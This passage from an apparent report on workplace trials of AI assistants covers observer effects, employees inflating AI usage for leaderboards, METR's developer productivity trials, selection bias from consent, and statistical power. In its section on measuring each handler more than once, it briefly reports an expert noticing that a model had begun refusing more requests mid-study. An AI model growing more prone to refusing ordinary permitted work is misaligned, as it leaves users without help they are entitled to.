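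The insurer might try to keep expectations neutral by warning staff that the assistant often makes mistakes. If claims handlers resemble the participants in these experiments, the warning won't prevent a placebo effect. Some of the treatment group's gain may then come from handlers' confidence in having help, which the control group lacks because it knows it has no assistant.

The placebo studies and the call-centre experiment may be compatible. People in the laboratory thought the AI was there to help them and had no job at stake, whereas the call-centre workers thought it was judging them, and many feared it would replace them. An assistant that drafts decisions seems closer to the laboratory AI, at least until it starts reporting to managers how often handlers correct it.

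### Ranking staff by their use of AI

Almog's freelancers hid their reliance on AI, but some large companies gave staff reasons to exaggerate theirs. AI companies usually measure and charge for use by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In the spring of 2026, Silicon Valley executives promoted high token use as a sign of a good employee, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded high token use. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

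Amazon had a leaderboard called Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes how some employees set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon paid for the computing. The company shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI".

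Amazon still tracks AI use, however, and its target is for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), engineering leaders called token use and adoption "deeply flawed" measures. They warned against turning them into targets, but also wrote that the measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter".

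The correlation may be real without showing that AI use causes the output. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner, and busy teams may use more tokens because they have more work. If output is measured by the number of code changes, a team can increase it by having agents write more code, whether or not anybody needs it.

The leaders advised managers to look closely at teams around the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to learn why they weren't using it effectively, and at teams around the 90th, to check that heavy use was producing results. They also told engineers that finding no benefit from AI was a legitimate conclusion, which they should document and raise with their manager. That policy is sensible, but engineers can avoid writing an explanation by running a few pointless prompts a week.

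The pressure to use AI can also reverse quickly. By mid-June, Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped employees' AI use because of the cost, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A developer at Meta could have been praised for heavy use in the spring and reached a limit by the summer.

These accounts come from journalists and from the companies themselves. Nobody randomly assigned staff to leaderboards, so there is no estimate comparable to Almog's 14% for the effect of pressure to use AI more. The reports show that some people inflated their use when their employer ranked them by it, but not how many did or how much of the total growth in AI use was inflated.

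### What this does to usage logs

Usage logs record what people did with the tool while they knew the company was counting, yet many trials treat them as objective because software collects them and nobody has to remember or admit anything. A claims handler can inflate the logs by opening the assistant on every claim and ignoring the draft, or make them too low by pasting a claim into a chatbot on her own phone. Surveys don't solve the problem of unrecorded use. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

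Bad logs do the most damage when researchers use them to estimate the tool's effect on the people who actually use it. In the earlier example, the assistant adds 3 claims a day for handlers who use it, and 60% of the treatment group do, so the group's average rises by 1.8. The insurer estimates the gain per user by dividing 1.8 by the share of handlers logged as users. If a leaderboard persuades another 30% of the group to open the assistant for show, the logs record 90% use, and the estimated gain is only 2 claims. If a third of the real users hide their use instead, the logs record 40%, and the estimate is 4.5, even though the assistant and the output are the same in both cases.

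The 1.8 doesn't depend on the logs, but it could still be distorted if the pressure changes the work itself, as it did when Almog's freelancers turned down good advice. It would also fall if handlers wasted time producing activity for a leaderboard.

Average token use can also mislead because a few people can account for much of the total. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft staff were spending between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens, while the median, based on a small share of the workforce, was $300. If 99 handlers each spent $300 and one spent $28,000, the average would be $577, nearly double what almost everyone spent. A trial could report a large rise in AI use because one person left an agent running.

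### Predicting the direction

As with the nurses and the phone workers, the direction of the change depends mainly on what workers think the observer wants to see. Almog's freelancers expected an evaluator to value independent judgment, and they were right about how their peers would mark them. Almog also cites work by Yang and colleagues, who found that physicians rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as weaker clinicians. Visible use will probably fall where workers take professional pride in their skill, but if a senior executive has announced an adoption target, logged use will probably rise whether or not the tool helps.

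Workers' behaviour also depends on which figures the observer can see. Almog's evaluator saw accuracy as well as switching, so workers who rejected good advice lowered their accuracy, which counted towards their score. If a manager sees only how often people use the assistant, workers can pad their usage without penalty. If a manager sees only output, handlers have no reason to hide their use of the assistant or show it off, though they may still hold back if they think higher output will lead to job losses.

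Some workers will avoid a tool because of what it records about them, whatever they think of AI. Almog points to research by Deivy Houeix on taxis in Senegal, where digital payments spread more slowly because they made drivers' data visible. Handlers might similarly avoid an assistant that timestamps every claim.

Before the trial, the insurer can have someone other than a manager ask handlers anonymously what their team leader would think of a person who accepted nine drafts out of ten. The answers may differ between teams, and managers may want different things. Suppose the claims director has promised the board 80% adoption, while the team leaders are former handlers who admire good judgment. A handler who wants to please both will open the assistant on every claim and then overrule it more often than she should. The logs will show nearly universal use but output will rise only slightly,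 and the insurer may conclude that the assistant doesn't work.

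## How asking for consent changes who is measured

Asking for consent can bias a trial even if nobody behaves differently once it starts. The handlers who decline may be the ones the assistant would affect most, or least. This is selection bias, which arises when those who join a trial differ from those who do not. Random assignment can't remove it, because the insurer can only assign people who have agreed to take part.

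Refusals alone don't cause the bias. If the handlers who decline would have gained as much as everyone else, the insurer gets a smaller trial but, on average, the right answer. The error depends on how joining is related to the gain:

average gain among joiners = average gain among everyone + (covariance of joining and gain ÷ share who join)

The covariance is negative when people with large gains are less likely to join, which makes the estimate too low. It is positive when they are more likely to join, and zero when the size of the gain and the chance of joining are unrelated. The insurer can't calculate it from the trial, because nobody measures the gains of people who stay out.

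### Developers in early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began two trials with software developers in 2025, and selection spoiled the later one. The earlier trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average.

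Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and earned $150 an hour. Because they listed the tasks before the coin toss, AI could not inflate the results by leading them to split one job into several, as it can in trials that count finished pieces of code.

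The developers completed 246 tasks. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as a change in time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this using the developers' own advance estimates.

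The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it took about 80. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Selection probably didn't bias this result much. Nobody raised concerns about losing AI during recruitment, although one developer said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Developers failed to finish seven tasks that they had to do without AI and six with it, and those who finished all their tasks were still 21% slower with AI. The finding applies to experts working on code they knew well, using tools that are now long out of date.

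### Developers in late 2025

METR started the second trial in August 2025, when AI agents that can write and test code by themselves were spreading. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the method. Ten of the original 16 developers had returned and 47 new ones had joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

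Both intervals include no effect, but METR was more worried about the developers and tasks missing from the study. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

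METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, and that the lower pay probably contributed. Because the pay fell while the tools were improving, the trial can't show how much each contributed to the refusals. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is also not a reliable measure of progress in AI, because the second figure excludes six of the original developers.

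Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This distorts the results in a different way from holding a task back. Suppose the insurer randomises claims instead of handlers. Half of the claims are simple and take 30 minutes with or without the assistant. The other half are hard and take four hours by hand but one hour with the assistant.

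| What handlers do | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | What the trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and finish every claim | 2.25 hours | 0.75 hours | AI cuts the time by two-thirds |
| Hold back all the hard claims | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | AI makes no difference |
| Enter every claim but leave the hard ones unfinished if they have to work by hand | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours | AI makes work 50% slower |

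If handlers keep hard claims out of the trial, its result is correct for simple claims, but the insurer might mistake it for a result about all claims. If they drop hard claims after the coin toss assigns them to be done by hand, even the comparison within the trial is wrong, because simple claims done by hand are being compared with a mix of simple and hard claims done with AI.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds on the true gain. That is likely, but it assumes the developers were right about which tasks AI would help with most, and in the earlier trial their expectations were badly wrong on average. If the tasks they held back were no better suited to AI than the rest, holding them back caused no bias. But a developer who says a task would take two hours with AI and 20 without is probably right that AI helps, even if the estimates are wrong.

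The developers in both METR trials were paid volunteers who chose which tasks to submit and would have lost only the fee by declining. A claims handler has to consider how a manager would react to a refusal, and may have to take whichever claim comes next. An insurer running a similar trial should therefore expect fewer refusals and fewer missing tasks than METR had. Some of that apparent improvement would come from handlers who wanted to decline but were afraid to.

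### Enthusiasts and sceptics at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's 400 handlers already have the assistant, and the insurer wants to know whether to renew the licence. It plans to take the assistant away from a randomly chosen half for three months. For 100 of the handlers, the assistant adds 10 claims a day. For the other 300, it adds 2. The average gain is:

(100 × 10 + 300 × 2) ÷ 400 = 1,600 ÷ 400 = 4.0 claims a day

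The 100 handlers who gain most also have the most to lose, since each faces an even chance of falling from 30 claims a day to 20. If half of them decline and everybody else joins, the trial can only measure the remaining 350:

(50 × 10 + 300 × 2) ÷ 350 = 1,100 ÷ 350 ≈ 3.1 claims a day

Only one handler in eight refused, but the estimate fell by more than a fifth. The result would still look sound, with two balanced groups and an ordinary confidence interval, because the interval covers only chance differences between the people who joined. If the licence pays for itself at 3 extra claims a day, the estimate is just high enough for the insurer to renew it. If 60 of the 100 had declined instead of 50, the estimate would be 2.9 and the insurer would drop a tool that adds 4.0 claims a day.

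The bias reverses if sceptics are the ones who stay out. Suppose that nobody has the assistant yet and that joining the trial is the only way to get it. All 100 of the handlers who would gain 10 claims sign up. Half of the other 300 decline, because they expect the assistant to waste their time or suspect that the insurer wants to replace them. The trial then reports:

(100 × 10 + 150 × 2) ÷ 250 = 1,300 ÷ 250 = 5.2 claims a day

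Trials that take away a familiar tool therefore tend to lose the tool's enthusiasts, while trials that offer a new one tend to lose sceptics. If half of each group declined, the estimate would be 4.0 again, even though 200 people were missing. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the result is biased.

Losing the sceptics may harm the insurer's decision less than losing the enthusiasts. If the handlers who decline the trial would also decline the assistant, and the insurer buys licences only for people who want them, then 5.2 is the right figure for the 250 who will use it. But the enthusiasts who refuse to give up the assistant for the trial would certainly use it afterwards, so an estimate that leaves them out is wrong for almost any purchase.

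### Shorter trials, better pay and fixed tasks

By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, listed no new trial comparing developers working with and without AI. METR has tried some of the alternatives it proposed in February.

One proposal was to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay participants more. Giving up AI for two weeks is much easier than for three months, so fewer enthusiasts should refuse. If only 10 of the insurer's 100 enthusiasts declined a two-week trial, the estimate would be about 3.8, close to the true 4.0. A shorter trial also restricts people less, because a handler who regrets joining is committed for less time. However, a two-week trial may capture little except the novelty of the assistant or, for handlers who already use it, the awkwardness of working without it.

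Higher pay can also reduce selection, but it needs more care at work. A bonus for handlers who lose the assistant is fair compensation, especially if their usual pay depends on how many claims they settle. If they receive it only for completing the trial, though, those who need the money are no longer free to leave. Paying them for each day completed would avoid this.

Another proposal was to give everyone the same task, so that people can't hold back the work they most want AI for. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

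Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so enthusiasts had much less reason to refuse. But the pilot only compared one model with another. An insurer choosing between two assistants could copy it, but an insurer deciding whether to have an assistant at all would still need some people to work without one.

An insurer could ask volunteer claims handlers to settle the same 50 old claims in a single day, half of them with the AI assistant. No customer would wait longer because of the trial, and a university could run it without showing managers any individual's results. But the volunteers could still differ from handlers who didn't volunteer, and 50 claims chosen by a researcher may not resemble an ordinary week's work. Handlers also couldn't learn which claims to use the assistant for, as they would in practice.

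### Randomising people instead of tasks

METR also considered assigning each developer to do all of their work either with AI or without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, because AI access would no longer be randomized task by task. But METR expected more people to refuse, since they would risk losing AI for all of their work instead of half, and it expected a less precise result.

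Randomising people lets each of the insurer's handlers decide once whether to join, without negotiating with a manager over individual claims. METR's developers didn't need this advantage. But the decision is a bigger one, and it is hardest on the handlers who rely on the assistant most. If the insurer respects their refusals, it has to accept some bias or change what it asks of them, for example by letting them state a preference or by varying when people get the tool.

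### Using records instead of volunteers

Researchers can avoid asking anybody to give up AI by studying how people already use it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times, depending on the person. The researcher thought the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

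METR's late-2025 trial missed tasks that developers refused to do without AI. The transcripts have the opposite problem, because they contain only tasks that people chose to do with it. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its estimates for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without AI, engineers would have built less or something different, so the time needed to reproduce their work by hand overstates the time they saved.

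Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, made a better comparison, using records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared how work changed in firms that had adopted the tools with how it changed in firms that had not yet done so. This controls for lasting differences between firms, but not for firms adopting AI just as they were about to speed up for some other reason. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, reviewing the extra code became a bottleneck. METR's two trials could not have measured that because they timed individual tasks.

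Using company records reduces the bias from refusals because researchers don't need volunteers. But workers whose data are already in a company system rarely get the chance to keep them out of a study, so the insurer can't treat a lack of refusals as evidence that the handlers agreed.

People are free to ignore a questionnaire, and answering one takes little effort, but the answers are hard to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the gap between what people believed and what was measured in the early-2025 trial. People's estimates of value need not match their speed on a task, but that trial is a good reason not to replace experiments with surveys.

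### Would compulsory participation cure it?

An employer that controls both the tools and the flow of work could reasonably argue that requiring all 400 handlers to take part would let the trial measure the whole workforce. An insurer whose claims system distributes cases automatically, on computers that cannot reach any other AI, would lose few people or claims to selection if it made the trial compulsory.

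In most offices, people who would have refused consent can still avoid the conditions they dislike. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind. One expected cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, because a control group can open a chatbot but can't easily get an experimental drug. Even METR's volunteers in early 2025 sometimes used AI on tasks they were supposed to do without it. Becker and colleagues found this in 3 of the 54 screen recordings they checked of such tasks, and at least one case was apparently an accident.

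Cheating can bias the estimate more than refusal would have. If the insurer forced the 50 enthusiasts who would have declined its trial to join, random assignment would put about 25 of them in the treatment group, where they would work as usual. Suppose the other 25, who lose the assistant, secretly use a chatbot on their phones that helps them just as much. Each still gains 10 claims a day, which raises the average of the 200 people in the control group by 250 ÷ 200, or 1.25 claims. The measured gain is then 4.0 − 1.25, or about 2.8 claims a day, compared with 3.1 in the voluntary trial.

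The insurer could monitor the control group more closely, but that would add to observer reactivity and would not cover handlers' own phones. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that they can admit it. Removing them gives an accurate result only if they would have worked at about the same pace as the rest of the control group if they had followed the rules. Handlers would also find an amnesty harder to believe from an employer whose instructions they had disobeyed.

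Handlers can also distort the trial while technically following its rules. Someone in the control group can put off the hardest claims until the trial ends or pass them to a colleague who has the assistant. The claims logs would still show that everyone took part, and the insurer might not notice that the claims missing from the control group were the ones the assistant helps with most.

It can do better by using what it already knows about the whole workforce. Suppose its records show that 100 of the 400 handlers used the assistant heavily before the trial, and that these are the people who gain 10 claims a day. If 50 of them join, they make up a seventh of the participants instead of a quarter of the workforce. The university can estimate the gain separately for heavy and light users and then weight the results by their true shares:

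(¼ × 10) + (¾ × 2) = 4.0 claims a day

The correction needs only the total number of heavy users, so nobody has to tell the insurer who refused. If the university also splits each group evenly between those who keep the assistant and those who lose it, the standard error rises only from about 0.64 to 0.67. The correction assumes that the heavy users who declined gain as much as those who joined. If the people who refused relied on the assistant most, the estimate would still be too low, though usually by less than without the correction.

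## Trial designs that respect workers and measure the right effect

Weighting the results can make up for some of the handlers who refuse a trial, but the insurer will get a better answer if fewer handlers want to refuse and those who do have nothing to fear. The protocol below suits an insurer that has not yet given its 400 handlers the assistant or decided whether team leaders should see how each handler uses it.

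| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two months before | The insurer and the union agree how the insurer may use the results |
| One month before | A university invites all 400 handlers, records their decisions and draws the groups |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Team leaders see a dashboard of individual figures for a random half of the participants; nobody has the assistant |
| Weeks 5 to 16 | A random half of the participants, drawn separately from the dashboard lottery, have the assistant |
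| From week 17 | Every handler can have the assistant, including those who refused the trial |

### Agree on the use of results first

The insurer should settle the terms with the union, or with representatives whom the handlers elect for the trial, before it invites anyone to join. The most important term is the two-year promise on jobs discussed earlier, which removes one of the best reasons to refuse. If the insurer has to wait for 36 handlers to leave over an ordinary year, each saving arrives an average of six months late, so the promise costs about 18 years of salary in total.

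The agreement should also ban the use of anyone's trial data in appraisals, pay decisions and dismissals. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy for studies of its own staff, *Research Involving Employees as Subjects*, bars an employee's decision about taking part from affecting performance evaluations. The insurer's rule has to cover the data as well as the decision, because a handler who joins could otherwise lose her job over a low score.

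Someone needs to check whether the insurer keeps these promises, and the university can do part of this because only it knows who refused. If the agreement lets the insurer send the university everyone's promotions and appraisal scores each year, the university can compare refusers with the other workers and tell the union the result without naming anyone. With 40 refusers, the comparison would detect only crude discrimination, but managers would know that someone was checking.

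The ban deprives the insurer of some useful information. Penda Health's clinics knew which clinical officers ignored the most warnings, so coaches could help them. An insurer that cannot act on individual figures has to train everybody, and its assistant may do less well than with targeted coaching.

### Hide who refused

Handlers should get their invitation from the university and answer it on a website they can open on their own phones. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) recommends that a third party without supervisory power recruit people, take their consent or collect the data. It also advises against paying participants in company perks or branded goods, which may suggest that taking part is related to the job. The university should therefore pay survey participants itself, in money. It should interview people away from the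 office, because colleagues can see who uses a meeting room there.

The invitation has to list the optional parts of the trial, which are the lottery, the surveys and the university's use of handlers' records. The university keeps the consent forms and individual data, and sends the insurer's technicians only a list of accounts to switch on.

Refusers can then hide among the controls, as in the earlier example with 60 refusals. If only 40 of the 400 handlers refuse, they work alongside 180 controls, and a manager who sees one of these 220 people has an 18% chance of seeing a refuser. Picking a handler blindly would have given her a 10% chance, so she has learned something, but not enough to act on. If r people refuse, the chance is:

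r ÷ (r + (400 − r) ÷ 2) = 2r ÷ (400 + r)

With 4 refusers the chance is 2%, and with 200 it is 67%. The protection is therefore weakest in the workplace where most people object, although refusers there are less isolated.

Hiding refusers in a larger group can also fail because a team leader with ten staff may guess who refused, or ask. If only participants got the assistant in week 17, the refusers would stand out at once, so the protocol offers it to everyone on the same day. For the same reason, a handler who withdraws in week 8 should be able to keep the assistant while the university stops using her data.

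A manager can also favour the 180 handlers who have the assistant, all of whom agreed to take part. This would hurt everyone who refused, even if the manager didn't know who they were, as well as the 180 controls who agreed to take part. Only the ban on using trial data and trial status in decisions about people addresses this.

### Give people fewer reasons to refuse

Developers stayed away from METR's study largely because they did not want to give up a tool they relied on, whereas controls in the insurer's protocol have never had the assistant and wait 12 weeks for it. The wait should also weaken the John Henry effect, since controls have no reason to prove that they can manage without an assistant they are about to get. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought researchers underused phased roll-outs, which companies often need anyway because they cannot equip everybody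 at once.

With staggered starts, the insurer loses its control group in week 17, so it cannot learn whether the gain lasts for a year. It also has to pay for 400 licences for a few months before it knows whether they are worth the money. If it would not buy them after a bad result, it should promise everyone access for a fixed period and say when that ends.

The consent form should ask separately about the lottery and the use of records. Suppose 30 of the 40 handlers who refuse the lottery let the university use their past claims counts. If they used to settle 25 claims a day and the participants settled 20, the university knows that the trial has lost some of the fastest people and can weight the results to account for this. The separate question adds little burden beyond a longer form, and it lets handlers see what happens to their data. According to the *2nd TwiCs symposium summary*,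 on trials that researchers embed in long-running groups of patients, Jon Nicholl of the University of Sheffield argued that all participants should receive information about data collection, storage and sharing, even in trials that do not ask consent for everything.

Employers could also borrow staged consent from those embedded trials. First, everyone decides whether researchers may follow their records and include them in future lotteries. Researchers then ask only the people picked by a lottery whether they want the new treatment. The others carry on as usual and are not contacted again, so they have less reason to feel disappointed or to compete.

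For an insurer that tests a new tool every few months, staged consent would replace repeated consent forms with one general decision a year and a specific one when a handler is offered a tool. But the general consent is vague, and handlers should be able to withdraw it at any time. People who decline the tool also dilute the measured gain, as in any intention-to-treat comparison. If 80% accept, the insurer needs about 56% more handlers to detect the gain equally well. The method suits handlers who work from home, because in a shared office those not offered the tool would soon notice it on their colleagues' screens.

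### Let some people choose

A preference trial lets people who dislike random assignment pick their own group, and the researchers follow them too. This hides refusal better, because whether someone has the assistant reveals little about whether they refused. If 15 of the 40 refusers choose the assistant and 25 choose to work without it, refusers make up 8% of the people with the assistant and 12% of those without.

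At the insurer, though, an open choice would let anyone keen on the assistant get it in week 5 by refusing to be randomised. The lottery would then keep mainly people who did not care whether they got it. Comparing workers who chose the assistant with those who chose to go without it would bring back the selection bias that the lottery was meant to remove.

A larger employer can avoid this by using two lotteries. The first decides who gets to choose and who enters the ordinary trial, and the second assigns the people in the ordinary trial. Suppose 70% of the people with a choice take the assistant. The 30% who decline it work just as they would have in the control group, so the only difference between the choice group and the controls comes from the 70%:

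average of choice group − average of control group = 0.7 × gain among those who want the assistant

If the averages are 23.5 and 20 claims a day, the gain among the 70% of handlers who want the assistant is 3.5 ÷ 0.7 = 5 claims. If the ordinary trial shows an average gain of 4 across all handlers, those who don't want the assistant would gain only about 1.7. The employer then knows that 280 licences for willing handlers would add 1,400 claims a day, while licences for all 400 handlers would add 1,600.

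The calculation assumes that being allowed to choose does not itself make people work better. A preference trial also takes handlers away from the main comparison. With 400 staff, the insurer has too few people to run one alongside the dashboard test, so it should follow the records of refusers who allow it and leave preference trials to larger firms.

### Randomise AI and visibility together

Almog's freelancers on Upwork took less good advice when an evaluator could see them taking it. To find out whether its own handlers react like this, the insurer has to vary visibility as well as AI, which gives four groups of about 90 participants. Each handler reads a true description of their own situation:

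| | Assistant from week 5 | Assistant from week 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Your team leader can see your daily output, your time per claim and how often you accept the assistant's drafts | Your team leader can see your daily output and your time per claim |
| No dashboard | Only the university can see how you use the assistant | Only the university receives your trial data |

All participants know that the other groups exist and that the insurer still counts claims for pay. The university deceives nobody, but the insurer has to make the descriptions participants receive true. Its contract must require the vendor to send usage logs only to the university, and someone outside the company should check that the insurer's technicians cannot open them.

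The ban on using trial data in appraisals makes the dashboard less realistic. A handler has less to fear when her team leader can see her figures but cannot use them against her, so the trial may understate how handlers would react to an ordinary dashboard. Almog's companion experiment suggests that some reaction would remain even with the ban. The insurer can solve the problem by keeping the ban after the trial, so that handlers in week 10 are reacting to the same conditions they will work under afterwards.

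The dashboard also makes refusers easier to identify. Team leaders can see figures for 90 of the 180 controls, so they know that those 90 joined. The other 90 controls and the 40 refusers have neither the assistant nor a dashboard, and the chance that any given one of them refused rises from 18% to 31%. The union could agree to a dashboard lottery covering all 400 staff, which would bring the chance back to 18%, but the refusers would be in half of an experiment they had turned down. The insurer should hold this lottery only if it would have introduced dashboards in stages anyway. Otherwise it should accept the 31% chance and state it on the consent form.

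### What four groups can detect

A trial splits N workers into four equal groups, and the standard deviation of their output is σ. Each group has N/4 workers, so the variance of its average output is σ² ÷ (N/4) = 4σ²/N.

With Y(a,o) as before, where a stands for AI and o for observation, the AI effect is the mean of the gains with and without a dashboard:

AI effect = ½ × [(Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)) + (Y(1,1) − Y(0,1))]

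variance = ¼ × (4 groups × 4σ²/N) = 4σ²/N

The interaction is the difference between the same two gains, without the half in front:

interaction = (Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)) − (Y(1,0) − Y(0,0))

variance = 4 groups × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N

With N = 400 and σ = 6, the standard errors are 0.6 and 1.2 claims a day. A plain trial with two groups of 200 also has a standard error of 0.6, so varying visibility doesn't reduce the precision of the average AI effect. But this average, 3.25 in the earlier example, describes an office where half the staff have a dashboard. To estimate the effect in an office where everyone has one, or in an office where no one does, the insurer has to compare two groups of 100, which gives a standard error of 0.85. That is enough to show that the assistant helps when its true gain is 4.0 or 2.5.

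The trial is too small to show reliably that the two gains differ. The true interaction of −1.5 is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, so the trial would fail to detect it about three times in four. When it did detect it, the estimate would average about −3.1, twice the true value, because only exaggerated estimates would be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detection, the interaction must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the standard error must be 1.5 ÷ 2.8 = 0.54. That requires 16 × 36 ÷ 0.54², or about 2,000 workers, and the insurer has 360 after 40 refusals.

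The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) explains why such trials disappoint so often. The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, and if it is also half the size, researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it. A 2023 follow-up with the same title shows how much this figure depends on the assumed size of the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect requires 4 times the sample, and detecting one twice as large requires no more people. The insurer's interaction is a little under half the average AI effect of 3.25, so detecting it requires about 19 times the 107 workers needed to detect the average effect.

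*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials that compare people with and without AI, gives a factor of about 4, which would lead the insurer to recruit far too few workers. It also recommends a stricter threshold than usual, a p-value below 0.005, for new causal claims about AI. The insurer would need about 3,400 workers to meet that standard.

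These figures assume that the insurer randomises individuals. If it assigned dashboards and assistants to whole teams of 20, and only 5% of the variance in output lay between teams, the variance of every estimate would almost double and the trial would need 3,900 workers instead of 2,000. Randomising individuals is the better choice here, even though some drafts will reach colleagues in the control group.

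### Measure each handler more than once

The insurer can make up much of the shortfall with data it already collects. Suppose the standard deviation of 6 describes a handler's average in a single week, so the variance is 36. Suppose also that half of that variance comes from lasting differences in speed between handlers, and half from week-to-week changes in each handler's speed.

Averaging twelve weeks of data reduces the variance from weekly noise from 18 to 18 ÷ 12 = 1.5. The lasting differences between handlers remain, because a slow handler is slow every week. To adjust for them, the university needs to know how fast each person was beforehand. The records from the four weeks before the insurer announced the trial are ideal, since nobody was reacting to it yet. The noise in those records has a variance of 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5, so they account for 18 ÷ (18 + 4.5) = 80% of the variance from lasting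 differences and leave 3.6. The total variance falls from 36 to 1.5 + 3.6 = 5.1.

With 400 workers, the standard error of the interaction is now 4 × √5.1 ÷ √400, or 0.45 instead of 1.2. The trial would detect an interaction of −1.5 about nine times in ten. With 285 workers, it would do so 80% of the time.

That is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the assistant helps everybody equally. If it adds 10 claims for a quarter of handlers and 2 for the rest, as in the example of the enthusiasts, the differences in gain add a variance of 12 in the groups that have the assistant, which measuring for more weeks cannot average out. The standard error rises to 0.67 and the chance of detection falls to 61%. Repeated measurement still makes the test far more likely to detect the effect, but the insurer needs about 620 workers and has only 360 participants.

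McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommended repeated measures for noisy outcomes such as business profits and household spending, and claims per week are similar. His summary in the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power* cautions against dividing the same period into ever smaller pieces. Sixty daily counts contain no more information about a constant effect than their total over 12 weeks. Power increases with a longer period or more accurate measurement of each period. McKenzie also advises adjusting for the earlier figures in a regression, which weights them by how well they predict later output. Subtracting them outright would leave a variance of 6.0 in this example instead of 5.1, and the gap widens when output is less consistent from month to month.

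Switching the dashboard on or off for each person halfway through would be even more precise, because differences between people in speed or in gain would cancel out. However, a team leader who has watched a handler for six weeks will remember what she saw, and the handler knows this, so the effect of being watched may continue after the dashboard is switched off.

The AI is more likely to change during a longer trial. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, though its name had not changed, while the team was still designing its study. The insurer should make the vendor keep one version of the assistant until week 16, or at least record every update. A frozen version may be out of date when the results arrive, but if the assistant changes during the trial, the result is an average across several versions and doesn't describe any product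 a company could buy.

### Start watching before the AI arrives

In weeks 1 to 4, half of the participants are on the dashboard and nobody has the assistant. Any difference between the two halves is therefore an effect of the dashboard on ordinary work, the +1 in the earlier table. With 400 handlers and adjustment for past output, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.3, so the insurer could expect to detect the dashboard's effect.

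The period also gives people time to get used to being watched before the insurer measures the assistant's effect. If the dashboard's effect shrinks from week to week, some of the reaction was to its novelty, and the later weeks are a better guide to normal work. If the effect holds steady, handlers do not get used to this dashboard, at least within a month. The period adds a four-week delay. Handlers don't get the assistant until week 5, so the insurer cannot measure before then whether being watched changes how they use it.

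### Bound the effect of pleasing the researchers

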